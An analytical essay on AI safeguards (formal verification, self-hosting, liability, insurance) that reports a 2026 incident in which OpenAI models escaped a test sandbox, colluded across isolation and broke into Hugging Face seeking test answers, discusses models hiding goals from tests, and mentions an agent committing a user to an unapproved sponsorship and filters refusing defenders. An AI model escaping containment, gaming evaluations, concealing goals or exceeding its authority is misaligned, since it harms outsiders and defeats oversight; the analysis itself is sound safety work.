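Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, replies to the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She quotes one critic, Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs can only describe a simplified picture of the world. His example is the Mars lander Perseverance. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the craft would land safely or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

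Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a machine's temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The verifier can rely on that prediction if it is always true. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system when they differ.

Critics doubt that such cautious models can be both true and informative. One comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the idea "risible", and another asks how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology. The record summariser shows why this objection is serious. To prove that a summary will not lead to an injury, the verifier would need a model of how doctors respond to summaries. A model that is certain to be true would have to allow for the doctor doing almost anything, including ignoring a correct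 summary, so the verifier could prove nothing useful about the patient. The hospital would do better to prove something about the text, such as that every severity matches the original report, which does not require a model of the doctor.

#### False assumptions

A valid proof can still mislead people if one of its assumptions is false, such as that the thermometer was accurate. Ammann responds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal proof at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage only if someone checks them. A guarantee that depends on an accurate thermometer is a good reason to install a second one, so the commenter who dismisses cautious models seems wrong to argue that a true guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

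### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple launched it and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, published in 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in places such as factories and power grids. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifier.

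The programme has since moved away from that goal. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's director said that frontier models would probably soon acquire the abilities that one part of the programme was meant to develop. ARIA cancelled that part and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, that timely international agreement on verifiers has become less likely.

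ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. They aim to produce proofs for software and hardware that people use, including code on Android phones and systems that contain AI agents. The programme ends in late 2027. Its new direction is more achievable because software is far easier to describe mathematically than a hospital or an economy. But even complete success would show little about whether anyone can guarantee what a frontier model does in the physical world.

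### Cheaper proofs and harder specifications

Formal proofs used to take a great deal of labor. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann notes that it took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. At that rate, about 344 lines per person-year, a 1,000-line program that checks a summary against the patient's record would take almost three person-years to verify.

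AI systems have made this work take much less effort. In a 2025 benchmark with over 12,000 specifications, ready-made models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, a team at the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on nearly every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. Because a program checks the proof, the AI that wrote it doesn't need to be trustworthy.

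The choice of theorem matters a great deal. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem about zlib, but it would be useless for compression.

The hospital would face the same problem with the earlier rule that every dose in a summary must appear in the patient's record. If the patient took 50 mg of a drug until March and has taken 25 mg since then, a summary that wrongly gives the current dose as 50 mg would pass. The hospital could require the most recent dose instead, but that rule would reject the correct sentence "reduced from 50 mg to 25 mg in March". An AI system could help prove that a program enforces either rule, but clinicians would have to decide which rule protects patients.

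Ammann's plan for the programme similarly concludes that people must be able to understand and audit the specifications and assumptions, because these are what they will have to trust as AI takes over the search for proofs. The programme is funding tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions. These tools would be especially useful if AI also drafted the specification, since a careless draft might leave out the requirement that is hardest to prove.

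### Why tests cannot rule out hidden goals

Nobody has a usable specification for some of the most worrying failures, such as a hidden goal that a model pursues only when it is not being tested. Developers look for hidden goals mainly by observing how a model behaves. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that such observation can never show that a model has no hidden goal, because a model that conceals its goal during tests produces the same results as a model without one.

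Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one always passes the tests. If a model with a hidden goal fails half the time, a pass lowers the regulator's estimate to about 5%. If a model with a hidden goal can recognise the tests and always passes them, the estimate stays at 10%, no matter how many tests the regulator runs.

Testing works much better for ordinary errors. If clinicians check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no wrong doses, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The test is informative because the sample resembles what doctors will see, and careless errors don't depend on whether anyone is watching. Seth and Sankarapu agree that behavioural tests are enough to support many claims about a model, including that its bias is within set limits or that it has a particular ability.

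For hidden goals, they want independent testers to examine the inside of the model with three methods:

- A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts, from a model's internal values, whether it is doing something such as deceiving the user.
- Activation patching changes some of those values while the model runs, to see which parts cause the behaviour.
- A before-and-after comparison checks whether safety training created the mechanism or whether it was already there.

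Testers would need access to the model's weights and internal values, and to a version of the model from before its safety training. Developers are reluctant to hand these over, so the paper proposes that testers work inside protected hardware, with pass marks set in advance, and publish their findings whatever the outcome. It describes probes and smaller patching experiments as feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of methods as not yet feasible for the largest models.

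Early results are encouraging. In one study the paper cites, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them will also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged answers would be deceptive.

Probes may be no more trustworthy than behavioural tests. A probe might respond to something that merely tends to accompany deception, and a developer could train a model to look good under the probe. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They reply that the three methods should have to agree, and that if testers cannot reproduce the results, governments should stop asking developers for such ambitious claims. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that internal evidence would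 make a hidden goal less likely without ruling one out.

Others argue that better tests, combined with a structured safety argument, should be enough, as they are in aviation. The paper argues in response that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, while frontier models have no comparable limits. It also reviews 21 AI laws and policies and finds that, in each of its seven main examples, the rules ask developers to show something that independent testers cannot verify. Only four of the 21 were checked against the original legal text, so the paper's ratings of individual laws are less certain than its general argument.

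A permission layer such as Tether restricts an agent's actions whatever the agent is trying to do, so it does not need to detect hidden goals. However, it cannot evaluate the wording of a summary.

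## When one safeguard replaces another and when it needs it

A permission layer can stop an agent from uploading patient records, but a hospital that installs one still has to deal with wrong summaries, vendors that switch models and patients who want compensation. The value of a second safeguard depends heavily on which safeguards the hospital already has. For example, proof of which model ran can be valuable to a hospital with a good contract, but a hospital that runs the model itself may have no use for it.

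### A test for two safeguards

Let V be the yearly value of a set of safeguards, meaning the loss that they prevent or recover in an average year. With no safeguards, V is zero. For safeguards a and b, calculate

V(a and b) − V(a) − V(b)

The two safeguards are substitutes if the result is negative and complements if it is positive. If it is zero, each is worth the same with or without the other.

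Suppose a provider has a 5% chance each year of serving a weaker model than it promised, and that doing so would cost the hospital $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. The hospital has negotiated a liability cap of $400,000 but notices only 10% of breaches.

| Safeguards | Average yearly value |
|---|---|
| Contract alone | 0.05 × 0.1 × $400,000 = $2,000 |
| Proof of which model ran, alone | $0 |
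| Contract and proof | 0.05 × $400,000 = $20,000 |
| Self-hosting, with or without the others | $50,000 |

The proof reveals every breach, so it raises the amount the hospital recovers under the contract from $2,000 to $20,000. With the proof but no contract, the hospital would learn of the substitution but nobody would owe it money. The test gives $20,000 − $2,000 − $0 = $18,000, which is positive, so the contract and the proof are complements.

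Self-hosting removes the provider and the whole $50,000 loss, so the contract and the proof add nothing to it. The test gives $50,000 − $50,000 − $2,000 = −$2,000 for self-hosting and the contract, and −$20,000 for self-hosting and the contract with proof. Self-hosting is therefore a substitute for both arrangements. The test gives zero for self-hosting and the proof alone, but only because the proof is worth nothing without a contract. Once the hospital has a contract, the proof is worth $18,000, and self-hosting reduces that value to zero.

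### What the example leaves out

The table does not account for deterrence. Suppose the weaker model would save the provider $60,000 a year. If the hospital notices only 10% of breaches, a provider that cheats expects to pay $40,000, so cheating is profitable. With the proof, it would pay $400,000, so it would serve the promised model. If every substitution were deliberate, the contract and the proof together would prevent the whole $50,000 loss, and the test result would rise to $48,000. Accidental substitutions are harder to deter, though the provider would have more reason to check its servers.

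The table also assumes the hospital wins every claim it brings, at no cost. Suppose instead that without a proof it has a 50% chance of winning and spends $80,000 on lawyers and experts. With a proof, its chance is 95% and it spends $20,000. The contract alone is then worth 0.005 × ($200,000 − $80,000) = $600 a year, and the contract with the proof is worth 0.05 × ($380,000 − $20,000) = $18,000. The proof now multiplies the value of the contract by 30 instead of 10.

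The sign of the result can depend on when the hospital checks the proofs. In the table, it checks them after doctors have read the summaries. If its software withheld every summary until a valid proof arrived, the proof alone would prevent the $50,000 loss, leaving nothing to recover under the contract. The result would be $50,000 − $2,000 − $50,000 = −$2,000, so the two safeguards would be substitutes. Doctors are unlikely to wait minutes for a proof, so for now the hospital should expect the safeguards to be complements.

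The cost of each safeguard affects whether the hospital should buy it, but does not affect the test as long as buying one safeguard does not change the price of the other. On the earlier estimates, running its own server would cost the hospital $485,000 a year more than using a hosted frontier model, far more than the $50,000 it would save here. Checking a random 1% of answers would cost about $400 and be worth up to $18,000.

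### Safety rules and lawsuits

For decades, economists have studied a similar choice between safety rules that apply before an accident and lawsuits that follow one. A technical guarantee resembles a safety rule if a law or contract requires it before anyone uses the system.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. AI vendors usually know more about their products than regulators do, which favours liability. The case for requirements in advance is stronger when nobody notices breaches or vendors cannot pay. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a provider has to keep producing proofs even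 if nothing goes wrong.

Shavell worked out the mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Each company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x)·q·min(H, A)

This is the earlier formula for a company with limited assets, but with the expected payment multiplied by q, the chance that a victim sues. The same formula applies to the hospital's contract if the cap replaces the assets and the 10% chance of noticing a breach replaces q. A provider that breaches the contract and causes $1 million of harm expects to pay 0.1 × $400,000 = $40,000.

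The regulator in this model cannot tell how much harm each company might cause, so it sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. If companies can also be sued for harm, the standard can serve as a minimum while the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above it.

In Shavell's numerical example, accidents cost between $10,000 and $100,000. With regulation alone, the best rule requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies also face lawsuits, and each has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best requirement falls to $70. It then affects only companies whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000. If each company has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the best requirement returns to $86.12 because liability is too weak to change any company's behaviour.

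Using both liability and the standard is often best in this model, even though they are substitutes by the test above. Shavell proves that raising the standard saves less when companies are already liable. In the example, an accident is certain if nobody takes any care, and it costs $55,000 on average. Either measure alone brings the average total cost, including spending on care, below $100, and adding the other saves a few dollars at most. A buyer can therefore have good reason to buy two substitutes if the second saves more than it costs.

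In *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Schmitz (2000) objects that the case for using both liability and regulation depends on courts awarding too little. If victims sue only 10% of the time, a court could award ten times the harm to make up for it. Schmitz shows that if courts do this and all companies have the same assets, either one alone does at least as well as the two together. The hospital can't easily use this solution. Tenfold damages would be $10 million, but the cap is $400,000, and American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms that set damages far above the likely loss. A proof that raises the chance of detection is more practical.

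Schmitz also finds that using both the rule and liability can help when companies differ greatly in wealth, because the rule controls the poor ones and liability controls the rich ones. AI companies range from small start-ups to companies as large as Google.

#### When nobody knows what courts will require

Companies may also take too little care because they cannot predict what a court will call reasonable. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990) analyses this problem for negligence. In a simplified example, a vendor chooses between three tests and thinks courts are equally likely to accept the basic one or to demand the exhaustive one.

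| Test | Price | Expected harm that remains | Total cost to society | Vendor's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | $175,000 |
| Full | $150,000 | $60,000 | $210,000 | $180,000 |
| Exhaustive | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 | $200,000 |

The full test is best for society, but the vendor buys the basic one because the vendor still has a 50% chance of owing nothing. If it knew courts required the full test, it would buy that one. If it were only slightly unsure what courts required, it would probably spend a little too much, since a small extra precaution would remove most of its legal risk.

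Now suppose a regulator requires slightly more than the basic test. In the model, the vendor concludes that no court will accept less than the rule, so it expects courts to demand the exhaustive test and buys that, even though the rule requires much less. The total cost falls from $250,000 to $220,000. For this reason, Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when companies also face lawsuits, the regulator should require less than the ideal amount of care. If testing came in finer steps than these three tests, the regulator could choose a minimum that leads the vendor to exactly the ideal level. If companies already take too much care, any such rule makes matters worse.

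Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, supply a mild assumption that the argument needed. Schmitz raises the larger objection that a regulator in this model could simply require the ideal level, so the model does not explain why anyone would use liability at all. This is a fair criticism of the model, but a regulator of AI rarely knows the ideal level. The regulator might know enough to require that a summariser copy drug doses correctly, and leave the courts to decide how much more a careful vendor should have done.

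Money cannot fully compensate some victims, such as those who die or are seriously injured. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that when such victims can also change their own exposure to the risk, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy may combine it with regulation. A patient whose heart condition goes untreated has such an injury, but patients often have little control over which software their hospital uses.

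### Insurance and prevention

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker found that whether people who buy insurance take fewer precautions depends on what the precaution does.

A precaution that makes a loss smaller is a substitute for insurance. For example, a program that copies the allergy list straight from the record limits the damage when a summary leaves out an allergy, so a hospital with such a program needs less insurance.

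Other precautions, such as testing the model before doctors use it, make a loss less likely. Ehrlich and Becker called this self-protection, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. Insurance weakens the hospital's reason to test because the insurer would cover some of the loss (moral hazard), but a lower premium for hospitals that test strengthens that reason.

Brookings adds that self-protection can make a buyer's position riskier. A hospital that pays for a test and suffers the loss anyway is worse off than if it had kept the money. Insurance removes that worst case, so a cautious hospital may be more willing to pay for prevention once it is insured.

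Suppose a test costs $25,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 3%. An uninsured hospital that considers only its average loss would save $20,000, so it does not buy the test. Now suppose the hospital is insured and the insurer charges 1.5 times the expected claims. If the insurer can see that the hospital has bought the test, the premium falls from $75,000 to $45,000. Buying the test then saves the hospital $30,000, so it does. If the insurer can't see whether the hospital has bought the test, the premium stays at $75,000 and the hospital saves nothing by buying it.

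Whether insurance encourages or discourages prevention can therefore depend on technical evidence. An insurer could use a proof to verify that every summary came from the model that passed the hospital's tests, without inspecting anyone's servers. But the insurer would still have to make the hospital bear part of each loss, because the proof could not establish that doctors read the summaries carefully.

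### Too little checking

Vendors also have to decide how much checking to pay for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that they will choose too little. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time. As the gap widens, companies find it profitable to deploy unverified systems, because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

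Suppose a $30,000 check would prevent $50,000 of expected harm. The vendor in the hospital example expects to pay only $2,000 under the contract, so it skips the check. If it expected to pay for all the harm, it would buy the check. Stronger liability creates demand for verification, and verification helps victims enforce liability, so the two are complements for society as well as for the hospital. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters. They also expect some companies to earn money by guaranteeing the results of AI systems and accepting liability when those systems fail.

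The argument is theoretical and probably applies more to some kinds of checking than others. A computer can check which model ran or whether a program meets its specification with little human help. A clinician still has to decide whether a summary has left out something important, so unverified output is most likely to accumulate in that kind of work.

### The safeguards against the six failures

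The ratings below are judgements based on the record summariser, and they assume that the hospital has only the safeguard in that column.

| Failure | Legal liability | Self-hosting | Technical guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider serves a different model | Weak, because the hospital rarely notices the breach | Strong, because the hospital loads the weights itself | Strong at revealing it, because each proof refers to fixed weights |
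| Patient data leaks | Partial, because damages cannot make records secret again | Strong against leaks by vendors, weak against the hospital's own mistakes | Partial, because protected hardware hides records from the vendor's staff but physical attacks can defeat it |
| The provider refuses, changes or withdraws the service | Weak, because standard terms give vendors wide freedom to do so | Strong, because nobody can recall the hospital's copy | Weak, because a proof can reveal a change but cannot keep a service running |
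| The promised model behaves badly | Partial, because the vendor pays only if the hospital can prove a broken promise or a defect | Weak, because the weights are the same, though the hospital can keep a version that passed its tests | Partial, because a verified program can block only the errors that someone has specified |
| The system harms outsiders | Partial, because outsiders can claim without a contract but must prove their case | Weak or harmful, because it removes the provider's filters and a possible defendant | Partial, because a permission layer blocks forbidden actions only if the operator installs it |
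| The harm exceeds what anyone can pay | Weak, because a court cannot collect money that a company does not have | None, because self-hosting adds no money to pay victims | Partial, because prevention does not depend on anyone's assets, but nobody can specify every catastrophe |

Self-hosting and technical guarantees are most interchangeable as protection against model substitution. If a hospital mainly fears losing its service, nothing else in the table can replace self-hosting. No safeguard is strong against the last three failures, so the hospital has to rely on several partial ones.

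### How proofs help in a dispute

With proofs, the hospital and the vendor can write a promise that needs almost no interpretation. The contract can name the fingerprint of the model's weights, require a valid proof for every sampled answer, and set a refund for each valid proof that is missing. In a dispute, the hospital only has to show the arbitrator that the checking program rejected the proof or that the vendor never sent one, without explaining how the model works.

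The same evidence can help the vendor. If the hospital claims that a wrong summary came from a cheaper model, a valid proof defeats the claim. That still saves the hospital money, because it can drop the claim early and look for the real cause.

The proofs could help patients even though they have no contract. If two patients' summaries carry proofs for the same fingerprint, the second patient can show that the same model wrote both, which would help under the EU directive's rule on products from the same series. Someone would have to keep the proofs until a claim arrived, possibly years later.

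For agents, a record of events matters more than knowing which model was used. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A log could show that he had asked for access to the event and never approved a sponsorship.

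The company that holds the log may also be the defendant, so Yao's proposal works better with a technical guarantee. The company can send the user a fingerprint of each log entry as the agent acts. If the company later edits an entry, the entry will no longer match its fingerprint. A match does not show that the entry was accurate, and a program that never recorded the sponsorship would leave no entry to check.

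The value of this evidence also depends on the liability rule. Trout finds that insurance improves safety most when the law holds a party liable without fault or holds one party exclusively liable. Victims would then have less need to prove who was careless, so a simpler liability rule can replace some technical evidence. Insurers would still want that evidence to set premiums.

A law can also make technical evidence a substitute for liability when the two would otherwise complement each other. The Ohio bill described earlier would presume that a verified developer is not liable, so the developer's technical evidence would protect it against victims' claims instead of helping the victims. The value of combining the two safeguards would then depend almost entirely on how good the verification was.

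### The defendant that self-hosting removes

A hospital that self-hosts its model no longer needs a vendor contract to protect it against model substitution, so the two safeguards are substitutes against that risk. They also score as substitutes when a genuine model behaves badly, but here because the hospital has lost a contract it still needs.

The negotiated contract described earlier was worth up to $28,400 a year against a flaw in the weights. If the hospital runs the same weights itself, it faces the same risk but can no longer claim under the contract. The test gives $0 − $0 − $28,400 = −$28,400. A negative result can therefore mean either that one safeguard makes another unnecessary or that it makes the other unavailable, and the hospital needs to know which.

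The injured patient can lose more from self-hosting than the hospital does. Suppose the hospital and the vendor are each liable for the full amount, and that by the time of judgment the hospital has a 95% chance of being able to pay and the vendor has an independent 80% chance. The chance that neither can pay is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%. If the hospital self-hosts and the patient cannot sue the model's developer, the chance that the patient goes unpaid rises to 5%.

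A finished product that a vendor installs on the hospital's own server avoids this trade-off, but the vendor will be reluctant to guarantee a version the hospital refuses to replace.

The hospital can also replace some of the lost protection with its own insurance. This works best if its insurer covers AI risks. Many insurers have obtained permission to exclude those risks, so the hospital should check its coverage before it gives up the vendor.

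### Technical guarantees on the hospital's own server

A hospital that loads its own weights doesn't need a provider to prove which model ran. If it rents the server, however, it needs attestation to help protect against the server's owner reading the records or tampering with the software. Attestation therefore complements self-hosting on rented hardware.

Outsiders may also want evidence from a hospital that runs its own machine. A patient who sues has no more reason to trust the hospital's logs than the hospital had to trust the vendor's. If the hospital cryptographically commits to its weights and logs as it uses them, the patient can later check that nobody has changed them. The hospital may gain little from this when it has made a mistake, so a regulator or insurer might have to require it.

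Self-hosting usually makes guarantees about behaviour more valuable. The hospital controls the software around the model, so it can put a verified program between the model and the patient records without asking a vendor. It also has a greater need for such a program, because it no longer has the provider's filters. Suppose an agent on a hosted service has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 million of damage, and removing the provider's filters raises that to 3%. A permission layer that blocks 90% of such damage would save an average of $9,000 a year on the hosted service and $27,000 on the hospital's own server.

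Open weights also let the hospital hire someone to examine the model's internal values, which a customer of a closed model normally can't do.

### When one false assumption defeats several safeguards

Adding safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of failures. If the misses are independent, all three miss a failure 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance that all three fail together because they rest on the same false assumption, the chance that a failure gets through rises to about 2.1%, or 21 times as much.

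A bad specification can make all three safeguards fail together. If the specification allows any dose found in the patient's record, a program verified against it will pass a summary that gives an outdated dose as the current one. If the vendor's contract uses the same rule to define errors, the vendor has not breached it. If the hospital uses that rule to test its self-hosted model, the model will pass even when it makes this mistake.

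A backdoor in the original weights causes a similar problem, because the provider's proofs remain valid and a self-hosted copy has the same backdoor. The vendor can say it supplied exactly the model named in the contract, so a claim for substitution fails. The hospital would have to show a defect or some other breach.

Attestation makes several assumptions depend on one signing key. The hospital may rely on protected hardware to hide its records, show which model ran and provide evidence of a breach. Someone who extracts the key can forge all of that evidence, and may also be able to trick the hospital into sending records to an unprotected machine. If that person works for the vendor, the forged evidence will support the vendor in a dispute.

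Financial safeguards can also fail together. If a flaw in a popular model injures patients at a thousand hospitals, the vendor may go bankrupt just as its insurer runs short of funds. The vendor's promise to compensate a hospital and the vendor's insurance both depend on such harm being rare, so they are not separate protections.

Catalini and colleagues warn about another shared weakness when companies use AI to check AI. Suppose a model makes an error in 2% of summaries, and a separate checking model misses 10% of those errors. Doctors then see errors in 0.2% of summaries. If the checker learned from similar data and misses 60% of the errors, doctors see errors in 1.2%, six times as many. The hospital may not notice the difference, and could make it worse by cutting clinicians' review time because the checker seems to work.

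The hospital can look for assumptions that its safeguards share by asking what each safeguard would do if a particular belief were false, such as the belief that the published fingerprint belongs to a sound model. It can then add a check that does not depend on that belief. For example, clinicians who did not help write the dose rule could read a sample of full records and judge whether the summary would have led them to the wrong treatment.

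Even a fairly weak check of this kind can help more than improving the existing safeguards. In the example with three safeguards, halving each one's miss rate to 5% would lower the chance of a failure getting through only from 2.1% to 2.0%, because all three would still depend on the shared assumption. An independent check that caught half of the remaining failures would lower it to about 1%.

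## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and how each safeguard performed

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test, which measured how well they could attack software. They reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

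Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it was an outsider, like the patient injured by a wrong summary. The AI services it asked for help refused, which was another of the six failures.

### Isolation without a proof

OpenAI called the environment "highly isolated", and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had tested and validated it. But the environment was an engineered barrier with no proof that it would hold, and it relied on another company's software, which had a previously unknown flaw.

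Testing a barrier gives weaker evidence that it will hold when the system behind it can keep trying to get through. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models took about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way through a barrier. A tester who makes 200 attempts has a 2% chance of finding one, while agents that make 17,600 attempts have an 83% chance.

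A formal guarantee would have needed a specification, such as "no program in the test environment can exchange data with a computer outside it". The proof would then have had to cover all the software the agents could reach, including the part another company wrote. AI has made such proofs much less work to produce, but OpenAI would still have needed that company's source code and a new proof after every update.

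A more practical design would assume that the agents already control that software, and prove that a small program outside it blocks every connection. Tether treats the model itself in a similar way. With this design, a flaw in the other company's product would matter much less, but staff would have to copy in everything the test needed before it started.

Even a valid proof about outside connections could have been too narrow, because it would not have covered communication between agents. OpenAI meant to isolate most of its agents from one another, but they found ways to communicate. The proof would also have depended on the hardware working and nobody changing the settings, much as the proof for the fever alarm depended on an accurate thermometer.

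OpenAI had other safeguards that it did not apply to this test. It switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking software because it wanted to measure their full abilities. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Without such protections, the test relied almost entirely on isolation to contain the models.

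OpenAI's monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations either. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight. People had also missed a warning. An internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious the May incident was.

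The company now builds its network controls so that a single compromise should not be enough to reach the internet. The extra barriers help most if they run different software, so that one flaw cannot defeat them all. There is still no proof that the controls are secure, but their security no longer depends on one product being free of flaws.

### Models that refused to help

Hugging Face's responders wanted to use AI to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

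The responders then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own hardware. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials referred to in the log stayed on the company's systems during the analysis. Self-hosting therefore protected Hugging Face against both a provider's refusal and a further data leak.

A contract would have been a poor replacement. Under its standard terms, Anthropic supplies outputs "as is", so Hugging Face probably had no claim over the refusals. Even under a much better contract, compensation would have come long after the responders needed the analysis.

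Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) points out that he has a commercial interest in open models, but his company's experience supports this claim. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, went further and argued against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models do not refuse.

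The company draws a more cautious lesson in its own disclosure. It says the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advises defenders to test a capable model on their own hardware and have it ready before an attack. This seems the better lesson, because a model that never refuses also helps attackers.

OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Such a programme could be a reasonable alternative for a hospital that cannot run a large model itself, but the hospital would have to join before an attack, and the provider could still change the rules. The hospital could instead rent eight H200 chips for about $1,200 a day at the CoreWeave price given earlier, but it would need time to set up the model and would have to send its logs to someone else's machine.

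The intrusion also shows a drawback of self-reliance, since the models breached Hugging Face's own systems. They exploited flaws in those systems and spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has fixed the flaws and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A hospital with two engineers would struggle to keep someone available at all times, and an open-weight model on its server would not find and fix every flaw in the rest of its network.

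### What Hugging Face has asked for

A victim cannot sue until it can identify a defendant. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its role on July 21. If OpenAI had kept no logs or stayed silent, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue.

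Delangue then demanded that OpenAI release the records of what its agents had done and commit $100 million of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The computing power was meant to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences, not to compensate the company for its own losses. OpenAI was not obliged to meet either demand.

On July 31 Delangue called the attack a crime but said he was having "good conversations" with OpenAI. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought he was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. That reason weakened in September, when Nvidia announced a $13 billion deal to acquire Hugging Face. But OpenAI is one of Nvidia's major customers, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an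 emoji* (2026), so Nvidia has a commercial reason to avoid a lawsuit.

There is no public sign that Hugging Face has sued, settled or waived its claims, and neither it nor OpenAI appears to have announced an agreement on the $100 million. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

The models also used an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured, and accessed four accounts on four other services. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners, and none of them seems to have made a public claim.

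#### Contract or tort

OpenAI publishes models on Hugging Face, so it has presumably accepted the site's terms of use. Neither company has publicly relied on those terms, and any private agreement between them has not been published. Such terms also cover ordinary use of the site, which is far from what happened in the intrusion. Claims in negligence or under California's computer crime law would suit Hugging Face better. That law lets the owner of a computer recover the cost of investigating unauthorised access.

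The sum might be modest. If 30 people spent four weeks on the response, at $5,000 each per week, the loss would be $600,000, less than 1% of the $100 million that Delangue requested. Gabriel Weil would have courts award punitive damages for this kind of near miss, but at nine times the loss they would add only $5.4 million.

The best-documented lawsuit comes from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an organisation that the models never attacked. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. LASST's founder said it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was taking no action. LASST alleges a breach of the computer crime law but sues under California's unfair competition law, which four advocacy groups used in November. It claims it was injured because its staff diverted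 dozens of hours to briefing people about the incident.

LASST is seeking an injunction against further unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents. It is not seeking damages, so Hugging Face would receive no money if the suit succeeded. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The case may depend on whether OpenAI acted "knowingly", because the computer crime law applies to someone who knowingly gains or causes unauthorized access. AB 316 keeps OpenAI from blaming the AI's autonomy, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST contends that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warning in late May supports this claim. OpenAI can respond that knowing about earlier misconduct doesn't mean it knew that agents would break into Hugging Face.

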